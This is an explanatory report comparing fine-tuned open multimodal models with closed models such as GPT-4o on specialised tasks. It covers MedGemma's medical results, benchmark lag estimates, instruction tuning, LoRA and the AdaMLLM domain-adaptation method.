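# Can Fine-Tuned Open Multimodal Models Match Closed Models Such as GPT-4o on Specialised Knowledge Tasks?

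## What open and closed multimodal models are, and what fine-tuning changes

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of the back of an eye and ask how far the patient's diabetic eye disease has advanced. Some of these models are open, which means anyone can download their weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, and train them further. Others are closed and run only on their owner's service, where users send questions and receive answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a closed model that many papers use as a standard for comparison. The question here is whether fine-tuning, which is further training on one narrow field, can make an open model as good as a closed one in that field.

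Fine-tuned open multimodal models can sometimes match closed ones. The outcome depends on whether the task mainly requires recognising things or broad knowledge and reasoning, where the test images come from, and which closed model is used for comparison. Results vary widely even within MedGemma, a family of open medical models from Google. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, compared it with Gemma 3, the general-purpose open model from which Google made it, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model from 2025. One test asked for the severity of diabetic eye disease on a five-grade scale, where random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 14.4% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 27.7%. After medical training, the 4-billion-parameter model got 64.9%. On the image questions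 of MedXpertQA, a set of hard specialist exam problems, medical training raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score only from 29.8% to 33.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.9% and OpenAI's o3 scored 67.5%.

The starting gap is the closed model's score minus the open model's score before fine-tuning, and the tuning gain is the number of points fine-tuning adds to the open model's score. The open model matches or beats the closed model when the gain is at least as large as the gap. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap on the eye photographs was 13.3 points and the gain was 50.5. On MedXpertQA, the gap was 29.1 points and the gain was 3.2.

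The open model does not always do better on recognition tasks, however. On a task of picking the right skin condition out of four, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 52.5% to 71.8% but still trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81.0%. Perhaps general models start higher here because the web has far more photographs of skin than of retinas, but this is a guess.

### From an image to an answer

Most open vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. A doctor might give MedGemma a retinal photograph and ask it to grade the disease.

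The vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. MedGemma's encoder, a version of a network called SigLIP, has 400 million parameters. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), software resizes the image to 896 by 896 pixels and rescales the pixel values to between −1 and 1. The encoder then divides the image into small patches and computes a vector for each, taking the rest of the image into account.

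The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand. It handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of a fixed length, and the encoder's vectors generally have a different length and follow a different code. The projector translates between them. In LLaVA, an influential open model from 2023, the projector was a single matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, gives the two steps as

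Z = g(X), H = W · Z

where X is the image, g the vision encoder, Z the encoder's output, W the trainable matrix and H the resulting "visual tokens". If the encoder's vectors have 1,024 entries and the language model's have 4,096, W is a table of 4,096 by 1,024 numbers.

Later projectors do somewhat more. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025) uses a small two-layer network to compress each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, so the language model has a quarter as many tokens to process. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, which preserves fine detail along with the overall content of the image.

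The language model then receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the doctor's question as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the sequence, and repeats both steps until the answer, such as "moderate", is complete.

The language model receives only the encoder's vectors, not the pixels. If the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for an eye with a few tiny haemorrhages and for a healthy eye, training the language model alone will not enable it to tell them apart. Google therefore fine-tuned MedGemma's encoder too, on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and text, of which 32.6 million were patches from tissue slides. It then had to readapt the language model to the changed encoder. LLaVA's developers used a method that needed less computing. According to the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), they left the encoder frozen,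 trained the projector on captioned images, and then trained the projector together with weights in the language model on requests and good answers. Two papers may therefore both report a "fine-tuned" model even though quite different parts were trained. Some developers leave all the original weights unchanged and train only small added matrices, a method called LoRA.

Some models do not fit this template. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) distinguishes models that join a ready-made encoder to a ready-made language model from "native" models, trained on images and text together from the start, and from models that feed the encoder's output into extra layers within the language model. OpenAI describes GPT-4o as a single network trained end to end on text, images and audio. Outsiders cannot inspect its weights to see how its parts divide the work.

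### Open weights, open source and closed access

In this report, a model is open if its weights are available to download and train further. For a model to be fully open source, the developer must also publish the training data and code, so that others can rebuild the model and check what went into it. MedGemma is open but not fully open source, since its training data include 51,049 skin images and about 32.5 million tissue patches from internal collections.

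Licences also matter. VentureBeat reported that Google restricted the use of its earlier Gemma models, under terms it could change at will, but released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. MedGemma 2 appeared on 3 December 2026, and Mohta and Golden (2026) present it in *Introducing MedGemma 2* as Google's most advanced open model for health care. It builds on Gemma 4, and its small version scores 82.3% on MedQA, a text-only medical exam, against 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026).

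With open weights, a hospital can run a model on its own computers, keep its scans in the building and choose which part of the model to train. With a closed model, the owner decides all of this. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune some of its models through its service, though it is now closing that option. Privacy also limits research. Sellergren and colleagues at Google used only public datasets to test models that sit behind public services, and did not run o3 on one large collection of hospital X-rays because of privacy concerns. As a result, their image-classification results include no OpenAI model. MedGemma's large lead on eye photographs is over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and does not directly show how it compares with GPT-4o.

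A closed model can also change while people are testing it. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 25 September 2026 reports that the company fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days earlier. OpenAI advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

### Base models and kinds of test

Fine-tuning is further, specialised training of a released open model, which is called the base model. MedGemma's base model is Gemma 3, and its fine-tuning data included 231,483 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports from a collection called MIMIC-CXR. If a hospital trains MedGemma further on its own scans, MedGemma is the base model. Sellergren and colleagues found that starting from MedGemma can work better than starting from Gemma 3, particularly when training data are scarce.

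In a zero-shot test, the model has had no training on the task and the prompt contains no worked examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, received an eye photograph and five grades to choose from. An outsider can check the prompt given to a closed model but not whether the model was trained on the task. Papers also use "zero-shot" loosely. Sellergren and colleagues call their whole image-classification comparison zero-shot, yet MedGemma had trained on 199,258 images from EyePACS, the collection that also supplied the eye test.

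That makes the eye test an in-distribution test, one that draws on the same source as the fine-tuning data. The test patients were new to the model, but it had already trained on the same type of photograph and grading scheme. An out-of-distribution test uses a source that no stage of the specialised training used, such as CheXpert, a separate collection of chest X-rays, in MedGemma's case. Performance on CheXpert was measured by macro F1, which balances missed findings against false alarms and averages the result over five conditions. The small model's score rose from 32.6 to 48.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0. So in this case the benefit of fine-tuning carried over to images from a different source. The difference between sources was fairly small, since the images were still chest X-rays and the five findings were the same ones that the researchers tested on MIMIC-CXR.

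Even this distinction is less reliable for general benchmarks. Sellergren and colleagues note that Gemma 3's training mixture is so large that it is hard to tell whether it already included a given test.

### The ingredients of a specialised task

A specialised knowledge task is one that a careful layperson could not do from the image alone, because the answer depends on what people in some field have learned. Examples include grading a retina, identifying a crop disease from a leaf, and working out from a fracture surface how a metal part broke. Counting the cars in a photograph doesn't qualify, because it takes no special training.

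An eye doctor who grades a retina uses several abilities. She sees tiny red dots and knows they are called microaneurysms. She also knows that microaneurysms alone indicate mild disease, while the growth of new blood vessels indicates the most advanced grade. She then reasons from everything in the image to a grade and a date for the next appointment. A single accuracy score combines these abilities, even though a model may be strong in one and weak in another.

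Researchers can separate recognition errors from knowledge errors by testing one step on its own, or by supplying it and seeing whether the answer improves. *See the World, Discover Knowledge* (2025) introduced a Chinese benchmark of 2,200 questions that tests first whether a model recognises an object, then whether it can answer a question about it. Models that recognised the object correctly could still get the fact wrong. *Too Late to Recall* uses a stricter design that discards every question on which the model misidentifies what is pictured. It then compares the model's recall of facts with that of the language model inside it, which receives equivalent information as text, so any shortfall must arise after recognition.

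*SimpleVQA* (2025) tested models on factual questions about images. The closed GPT-4o scored 56.2% and the open Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 51.7%. When the researchers asked only for the basic fact behind each question, the open model was slightly ahead, 59.6% to 56.9%. When they supplied that fact and asked the original question again, it led again, 64.2% to 61.7%, though both models still got more than a third of the answers wrong. The differences are small, and I would not rely much on any one of them, but they suggest that the open model's deficit lay in connecting the two steps more than in either step alone.

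Reasoning can also be the bottleneck. *Lost in Perception* (2026) took physics problems that models had failed because they misread the picture, and gave the models a perfect description written by a person. The closed Gemini 2.5 Flash then solved 61.0% of the problems it had failed, but the open Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7.0% of its own, so better vision would have helped Llama little on those problems. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) formally distinguishes the two kinds of failure. Let e(I) be the evidence that a model extracts from image I. A perceptual failure occurs when e(I) lacks the detail that decides the question, and a process failure occurs when e(I) contains the detail but the answer does not follow from it.

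Song, Ou and colleagues (2025) built *VisualPuzzles* to test reasoning with visual puzzles that need little specialist knowledge. They found that models with strong scores on knowledge-heavy benchmarks did not reliably do well on these puzzles.

Fine-tuning on labelled images most directly trains the first two abilities, seeing a feature and naming it. This is consistent with MedGemma's large gain on eye photographs and small gain on specialist exam problems, although two tests are too few to confirm this.

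### GPT-4o as the yardstick

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and its launch post, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), partly explains why researchers adopted it. The company reported record results on vision tests. From the first day, developers could send the model text and images through the API, the interface that lets other software use it, at half the price of the earlier GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI also offered snapshots, dated versions whose behaviour stays consistent, so researchers could name the exact version in a paper and others could test the same one later.

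Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* page ranks the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o fourth of 69 tracked models at its release, but 173rd of 248 in December 2026. An open model that matches GPT-4o today is therefore matching a model well behind current closed ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 family.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Business and education customers kept access to it in their custom assistants until 3 April.

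The API has followed a slower timetable. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the first snapshot, from May 2024. That snapshot is no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns, so it has presumably been shut down. The August and November 2024 snapshots are still available, but OpenAI plans to shut both down on 14 January 2027. It recommends replacing them with GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o. After the January shutdown, researchers can still quote GPT-4o's published scores but will have no ordinary way to run it on a new test, whereas they can keep testing an open model if they have a copy of its weights.

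## How far apart open and closed models are before any fine-tuning

As of late 2026, several open models match or beat GPT-4o on general image questions without any specialised training. Open models trail the newest closed models by roughly four to seven months, depending on the test and how the gap is measured.

### Measuring the lag in months

The research group Epoch AI bases its estimates of the lag on an index of general ability. Different models have taken different tests, and 60% on a hard test may be a better result than 90% on an easy one, so Epoch fits one statistical model to all the scores together. It assumes that the score of model m on test b follows

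score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, α_b is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The fitted capability, rescaled, is the model's index score. GPT-5 has 150 points and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o has about 129.

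In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by three months on average, or about 7 points. Its May 2026 estimate was four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The first estimate covers almost three years and the second only five months, so the extra month is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and it averaged four months. Epoch repeatedly resampled its test scores and refitted the index, and it leniently counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch required the open model's index score to be higher outright,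 the lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up under the strict rule, but it probably had under the lenient rule, because the uncertainty on each score is several points.

Epoch AI also found that the top index score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals a lag of about seven months, which is a longer but cruder estimate.

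Even these figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Closed labs also hold back some of their strongest models, so those models have no index score.

Later reports describe a similar gap. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put Chinese open models four months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026, would have cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on a different index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But it did not count as open because Moonshot did not publish the weights at launch (Pearl, 2026, *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*). Closed models were improving too. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Google's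 Gemini 4 Argon reached 166 on Epoch's index the same month, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places by November.

Epoch's index is a poor guide to vision, however. Models that accept no images, such as OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, have index scores too.

### The lag on image tests

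The lag is longer on at least one visual test. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly, which measures visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos from three IKEA builds. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 80% in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026).

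If scores on this test had risen steadily, at about 5 points a month, a model seven months behind would score about 36 points lower. But the test is small, so if each photo counts equally, chance alone could move a score of 80% by about 10 points either way.

Open models may be weaker at vision than at text, but the comparison is loose. Epoch's strict count on the general index already showed a lag of six months, and its estimate for cybersecurity, where images matter little, was six to seven. One of its researchers has argued in an Epoch AI newsletter that visual and spatial reasoning lags behind text-only reasoning in AI generally, so closed models share at least some of the weakness.

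Closed models also lead on another spatial test, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which a model draws the floor plans of 50 flats, each from about 20 interior photos. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, level with humans, on a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones 1. The best open model listed, Moonshot's Kimi K3, ranked 20th out of 34. It was released in July 2026 and ranked just above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and well below GPT-5.5 from April, so on this test it was at least three months behind closed models when it came out.

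Roboflow's *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Kimi K3* compares two models released in the same month. Roboflow sells tools for building computer-vision systems, and its tests reflect the sort of work its customers do. GPT-5.6 Sol, the closed model, averaged 72.4% and Kimi K3 averaged 56.0%. The gap varied a lot by task:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 74.3% | 46.0% | 28.3 |
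| Reasoning about an image | 66.0% | 42.4% | 23.6 |
| Locating objects | 68.4% | 51.9% | 16.5 |
| Identifying objects | 89.6% | 81.3% | 8.3 |
| Reading text | 63.6% | 58.6% | 5.0 |

Both models ran at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much they reason before answering. At high effort, Kimi K3's reasoning score rose from 42.4% to 74.2%, above Sol's 71.7%, but each question cost about 50 times as much as at low effort and about twice as much as with Sol at high effort. Kimi K3's score for reading text rose only from 58.6% to 61.8%. Roboflow lists no high-effort scores for Kimi K3 on the other three tasks, so the 16-point overall gap applies only to the low setting.

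Closed models also differ widely from one another. On Chartography, a test of reading professional charts such as survival curves and contour maps, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71%, Claude Opus 5.5 66.3% and GPT-6 Sol 53.6%, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. The gap between the two GPT-6 models is about as large as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on Roboflow's test. On expert scientific images, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64% in Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026).

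### Untuned open models against GPT-4o

GPT-4o does much worse against current open models. *From Stages to States* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of untuned models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 250 from each of eight public collections. The collections are PMC-VQA (medical images), DrivingVQA (road scenes), Visual7W (everyday photos), AI2D (science diagrams), CV-Bench (spatial perception), GeoQA (geometry), ChartQA (charts) and MMMU (college-level subjects). The table gives eight of the models' average scores and their scores on three of the collections, in per cent.

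| Model | Access | Average | Medical images | Geometry | College subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 71.7 | 62.4 | 44.8 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | open | 71.6 | 51.6 | 68.8 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 79.6 | 68.8 | 87.6 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | open | 80.7 | 63.2 | 91.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 81.1 | 72.4 | 82.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 83.0 | 70.8 | 87.6 | 74.4 |
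| Kimi K3 | open | 85.7 | 71.6 | 91.6 | 80.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | closed | 86.9 | 74.0 | 95.2 | 88.0 |

Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o are effectively tied on average, with a difference of three questions out of 2,000. This is largely because GPT-4o does very badly on geometry. Without the geometry questions, GPT-4o would lead by 75.5% to 71.9%, and on medical images it leads by almost 11 points.

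The larger open models compare better with GPT-4o. Qwen3.6-27B beats GPT-4o on all three collections shown, and Kimi K3 beats GPT-4o by 14 points overall. Each collection has only 250 questions, so differences of less than about 6 points could be chance, and Qwen3-VL-235B is best regarded as level with GPT-4o on medical images. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent closed model and the cheapest in its family, averaged 71.0%, slightly below GPT-4o.

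These conditions are fairly easy for any model. The questions come from public collections, which developers may have included in their training data. Yu and colleagues had one Gemini model explain each correct answer and another judge the explanation, and they discarded questions whose explanations failed that check. This may have removed some of the questions that are hardest to reason about.

### Why test results disagree

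Kimi K3 is 2.7 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in Yu and colleagues' test but 16.4 points behind it in Roboflow's. Part of the reason is probably that the tests require different kinds of answer. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to pick the right option, while Roboflow's tasks include marking where an object is and counting objects, which a model can get wrong even when it understands the picture. The effort setting also matters, as Kimi K3's reasoning score shows.

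The same influences can affect developers' own score tables, where the developer controls them. A company chooses which test results to publish and usually runs its model at the most favourable setting. It may also let the model crop and enlarge images or run code, which an independent tester may not allow. This is honest if the company discloses it, but the scores can be well above what a user gets from a cheaper setting. Academic authors make similar choices. Yu and colleagues' training method lets a model revise its answers over nine rounds, and they report the round with the highest accuracy.

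Independent tests can also underrate open models. Several companies may host the same open model, and a faulty or compressed copy will score lower than the original. A tester who rents such a copy may mistake its score for the original model's.

The scoring rule can affect a model's score as much as the questions do. Artificial Analysis ran each task in its scientific-image test three times, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 64% is the share of tasks it got right all three times. Models that solve similar numbers of tasks at least once can differ widely in how many they solve every time.

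### Two targets for fine-tuning

Matching GPT-4o and matching current frontier models are therefore separate questions, and the answer to each depends on the base model. Most hospitals and university groups could not fine-tune an open model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so they are more likely to start from one the size of Qwen3-VL-8B or Qwen3.6-27B.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 10.8 points below GPT-4o and 20.8 below GPT-5.5 on Yu and colleagues' medical questions. Qwen3.6-27B already scores 6.4 points above GPT-4o and only 3.6 below GPT-5.5. If a team fine-tunes Qwen3.6-27B and reports that it beats GPT-4o on questions like these, the model may have been ahead before the training.

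The gap between open and frontier models also depends on how much broad knowledge the test requires. Qwen3.6-27B trails Grok 4.6 by 5.2 points on the medical images but by 26 points on the college-level subjects. MedGemma showed a similar pattern, with a much larger starting gap on specialist exam problems than on eye photographs.

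## How instruction tuning adapts a model to a specialised field

Instruction tuning trains a base model on requests, here usually with an image, each paired with a good answer. A team that wants Qwen3.6-27B to grade eye photographs has to collect the photographs, write the pairs, discard the bad ones, train the model and decide which saved version to keep. Writing the pairs is often the hardest part, because a hospital may have plenty of images but few written questions and answers about them.

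### Turning images into requests and answers

Some collections label each image with, for example, a disease grade or a species, and these labels are easy to convert into training questions. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Vision and Language*, turned labelled pictures of flowers, cars and dogs into four-option multiple-choice questions. The answers are as reliable as the labels, but a model trained on nothing else only practises picking an option.

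In the first stage of LLaVA's training, the developers took 595,000 captioned images, added a request to describe each image briefly, and used the caption as the answer. This is easy to do, but every example sets the same task. For the second stage, they had GPT-4 write the examples from text alone, using captions and the coordinates of boxes around the objects. According to *Visual Instruction Tuning*, it produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that need reasoning. For a picture of people packing a car with luggage, for example, GPT-4 wrote a question about the challenges they face. Because GPT-4 was not given the images, it could not write questions about details that the captions and boxes left out.

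Models that write training data also make mistakes, which the model being trained learns to repeat, so teams filter the generated data before training. Many teams also mix in general material. About 40% of the instruction data for Keye-VL-2.0, an open model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, is text without images, which its developers included to protect the model's language ability (*Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026).

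### The training objective

Training adjusts the weights to make the good answers more probable. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoVFT*, write the quantity to minimise, called the loss, as

L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, Q, I)

where I is the image, Q the request, aₜ the t-th token of the good answer, and p the probability that the model gives to that token after the image, the request and the earlier answer tokens.

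Suppose the right answer for an eye photograph is the single token "moderate". The loss is 2.30 if the model gives that token a probability of 0.1, and 0.11 if it gives a probability of 0.9. The training software calculates how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. It repeats this for thousands of batches of examples. "Moderate" becomes more probable after photographs like this one, even though nobody gives the model a rule about microaneurysms.

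The sum covers only the answer tokens because the user will supply the image and the request, so the model only has to produce the answer. If the loss also covered the request, much of the training would go into predicting the same question about disease grades repeatedly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorise prompts. Visual tokens could not be included anyway, because they are vectors with no counterpart in the model's vocabulary. The image and request still affect training because every answer probability depends on them.

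The convention of counting only the answer tokens in the training loss may not be the best choice, at least for text. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 text models with different weights on request and answer tokens. Counting only the answer did not give the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best setting improved on it by 6.55% on average, but by under 5% in nine of the 15 cases. The researchers also picked that setting from dozens using the same benchmarks, which inflates the measured gain. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that a small weight on the request helps when the training answers are short. Specialised image tasks often have one-word answers, so a small request weight seems worth testing there.

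### Choosing which parts to train

A team can train the vision encoder, the projector, the language model or any combination of them. Wu and colleagues compared two of these choices on ten specialised datasets, using the open model VILA-7B. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Part trained | Crop diseases | Cars | Dog breeds | Satellite images | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 76.3 | 78.3 | 79.5 | 59.9 |
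| Encoder only | 62.1 | 86.8 | 71.4 | 67.4 | 61.8 |
| Projector only | 49.0 | 75.6 | 69.0 | 65.6 | 56.6 |

Training the encoder can help the model detect details it previously missed, which probably explains the 15-point gain on crop diseases. But it can also make results worse, because the encoder's vectors change while the language model stays the same, so the language model may no longer interpret them correctly. The falls on dogs and satellite images may also be partly due to the researchers leaving a fifth of the categories out of training to test the models on unfamiliar ones.

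Training the projector can better match the encoder's vectors to the language model's. Neither the projector nor the language model can recover a detail that the encoder misses, but training the language model can still raise accuracy considerably. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, training only the language model raised accuracy on cars from 80.2% to 94.2%. The encoder must already have captured most of the differences between the cars, and the language model had to learn which name went with which car. On radiology questions, the same method added less than two percentage points.

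A team can find out in advance whether a model's encoder already captures the information a task needs by using a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the frozen encoder's vectors. If the probe can separate the categories, the encoder has captured the information. Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) tested several models this way in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*. On blood cells, the probe on the open Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 96.2% right, but the full model got only 13.2% when asked to choose from a list, about what guessing would give. OctoMed, a version of the model with extensive medical tuning, got 76.0%, though its probe score was still 96.2%. The gain therefore came from better use of information that the encoder already supplied.

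Tissue images gave a very different result. The probe scored 48.3% before medical tuning and 52.0% after, while a specialist vision model scored 71.6%. The full model's accuracy rose only from 10.4% to 12.7%. The encoder was at least part of the problem on these images, but the full model also made poor use of the information the encoder captured.

Researchers disagree about whether to train the encoder by default. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same 665,000 general examples with the encoder frozen and with it trainable. Training the encoder raised the average over 12 benchmarks from 58.9% to 59.3% and improved results on only six of them. They argue that different requests place conflicting demands on the encoder, since locating a small object requires fine detail while writing a caption requires the overall scene. *FineViT* (2026) reports that a frozen encoder is good enough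 for general tasks but that training it is essential for fine detail and exact position. Many specialised tasks depend on fine detail, and their requests are more alike than those in a general mixture, so the case for training the encoder is probably stronger there. However, the encoder may adapt too narrowly if it is trained on very few kinds of task. For this reason, *VIGiA* (2026), which presents a model that guides people through tasks such as cooking, froze the encoder in the last stage of training.

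### LoRA

Whichever part a team trains, it can update all the weights in that part or use LoRA, which leaves them fixed and trains a small addition. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many.

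The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so adding it can change every entry of W, but the resulting change to the output is always a combination of the same 16 directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a new task needs few such directions. Every entry of B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins. After training, the team can permanently add BA to W, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

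LoRA mainly saves memory, because training software stores extra numbers for every weight it updates. For GPT-3, a text model with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank-4 additions to only some of the matrices, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hospital could keep one copy of a base model and a small file for each department.

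*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports text experiments with ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the added matrices could store. It worked best when applied to all the layers. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and many later teams did the same. This gave clearly worse results, even with the same number of trainable weights. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was also about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. A poor result from LoRA may therefore reflect poor settings. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, even when the models score equally.

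### Choosing a checkpoint

During training, the team saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later picks one. The loss on the training examples is a poor guide because it also falls when the model memorises them. Teams usually score each checkpoint on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of both training and the final test, and keep the best one. If the team picks the checkpoint by its score on the final test, that score will overstate how well the model handles new examples.

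The validation images also need to resemble the images people will use the model on. A checkpoint that does best on photographs from one camera may not do best on photographs from another. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier work for neglecting this step and argues that validation should predict performance both inside and outside the training field.

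### AdaMLLM

In *On Domain-Adaptive Post-Training for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) carried out the whole procedure in biomedicine, food and remote sensing (satellite and aerial images), and called the resulting models AdaMLLM. Earlier teams had used closed models to write the training tasks, which meant sending the data to those models. Cheng and colleagues instead tuned an open model to write the tasks.

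The researchers started with LLaVA-v1.6-8B and trained it on existing general data covering 191 kinds of task. The model learned to take an image and its caption and write a request, a short precise answer, and a longer answer with reasoning. Early versions mostly ignored the captions, which contain much of the expert knowledge, so the researchers replaced 10% of the training images with blank ones to make the model use the text. The method still depends indirectly on a closed model, because GPT-4V wrote the captions and longer answers in the general data. But a hospital using the method would not have to send its own images anywhere.

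The model that wrote the tasks lacked expert knowledge and made many mistakes, so a second open model, Llama-3-8B, checked whether each short answer followed from the longer one. The researchers discarded open-ended tasks and those whose two answers disagreed, keeping about 30%. This check works without a correct answer for comparison because the two answers are more likely to contradict each other when the model that wrote them lacks the relevant knowledge. However, a task still passes if both answers contain the same mistake. Before filtering, human raters scored the accuracy of the biomedical answers at 64 out of 100 for the short ones and 61 for the longer ones. After filtering, the score was 75.

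For each task that passed the filter, the researchers joined the two answers, using the longer one as the reasoning and the shorter one as the conclusion. They then trained three base models on captions and tasks together, updating all the weights in one pass through the data. Writing and filtering the tasks for 100,000 images took about 12.5 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The longest training run for the 8-billion-parameter model took 23 hours on eight A100s.

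The table shows each base model's average score before and after training, calculated from the published results on seven biomedical, four food and four remote-sensing measures.

| Base model | Biomedicine | Food | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 41.2 → 55.7 | 37.1 → 40.3 | 47.9 → 58.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-8B | 44.7 → 60.3 | 33.8 → 42.0 | 53.8 → 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 53.9 → 62.0 | 48.0 → 47.8 | 52.9 → 69.1 |

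The biomedical gains are large for all three models. On food, the strongest base model gained nothing overall, because it got worse at recognising a dish's ingredients, which cancelled small gains elsewhere. The remote-sensing averages overstate the improvement, because one of the four tests asks for captions in the style of a collection that was also in the training data. LLaVA's score on that test rose from 26.1 to 72.1. Without it, LLaVA's average gain falls from 17.0 points to 7.3.

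Cheng and colleagues also compared their synthetic tasks with tasks from other sources, using the same image collections and training method. For LLaVA-v1.6-8B, the average scores were:

| Field | Rival source of tasks | Score with rival's tasks | Score with AdaMLLM's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Hand-written rules | 34.1 | 42.0 |
| Biomedicine, original captions | GPT-4, text only | 46.1 | 58.3 |
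| Biomedicine, refined captions | GPT-4V | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| Remote sensing | GPT-4o | 61.8 | 70.8 |

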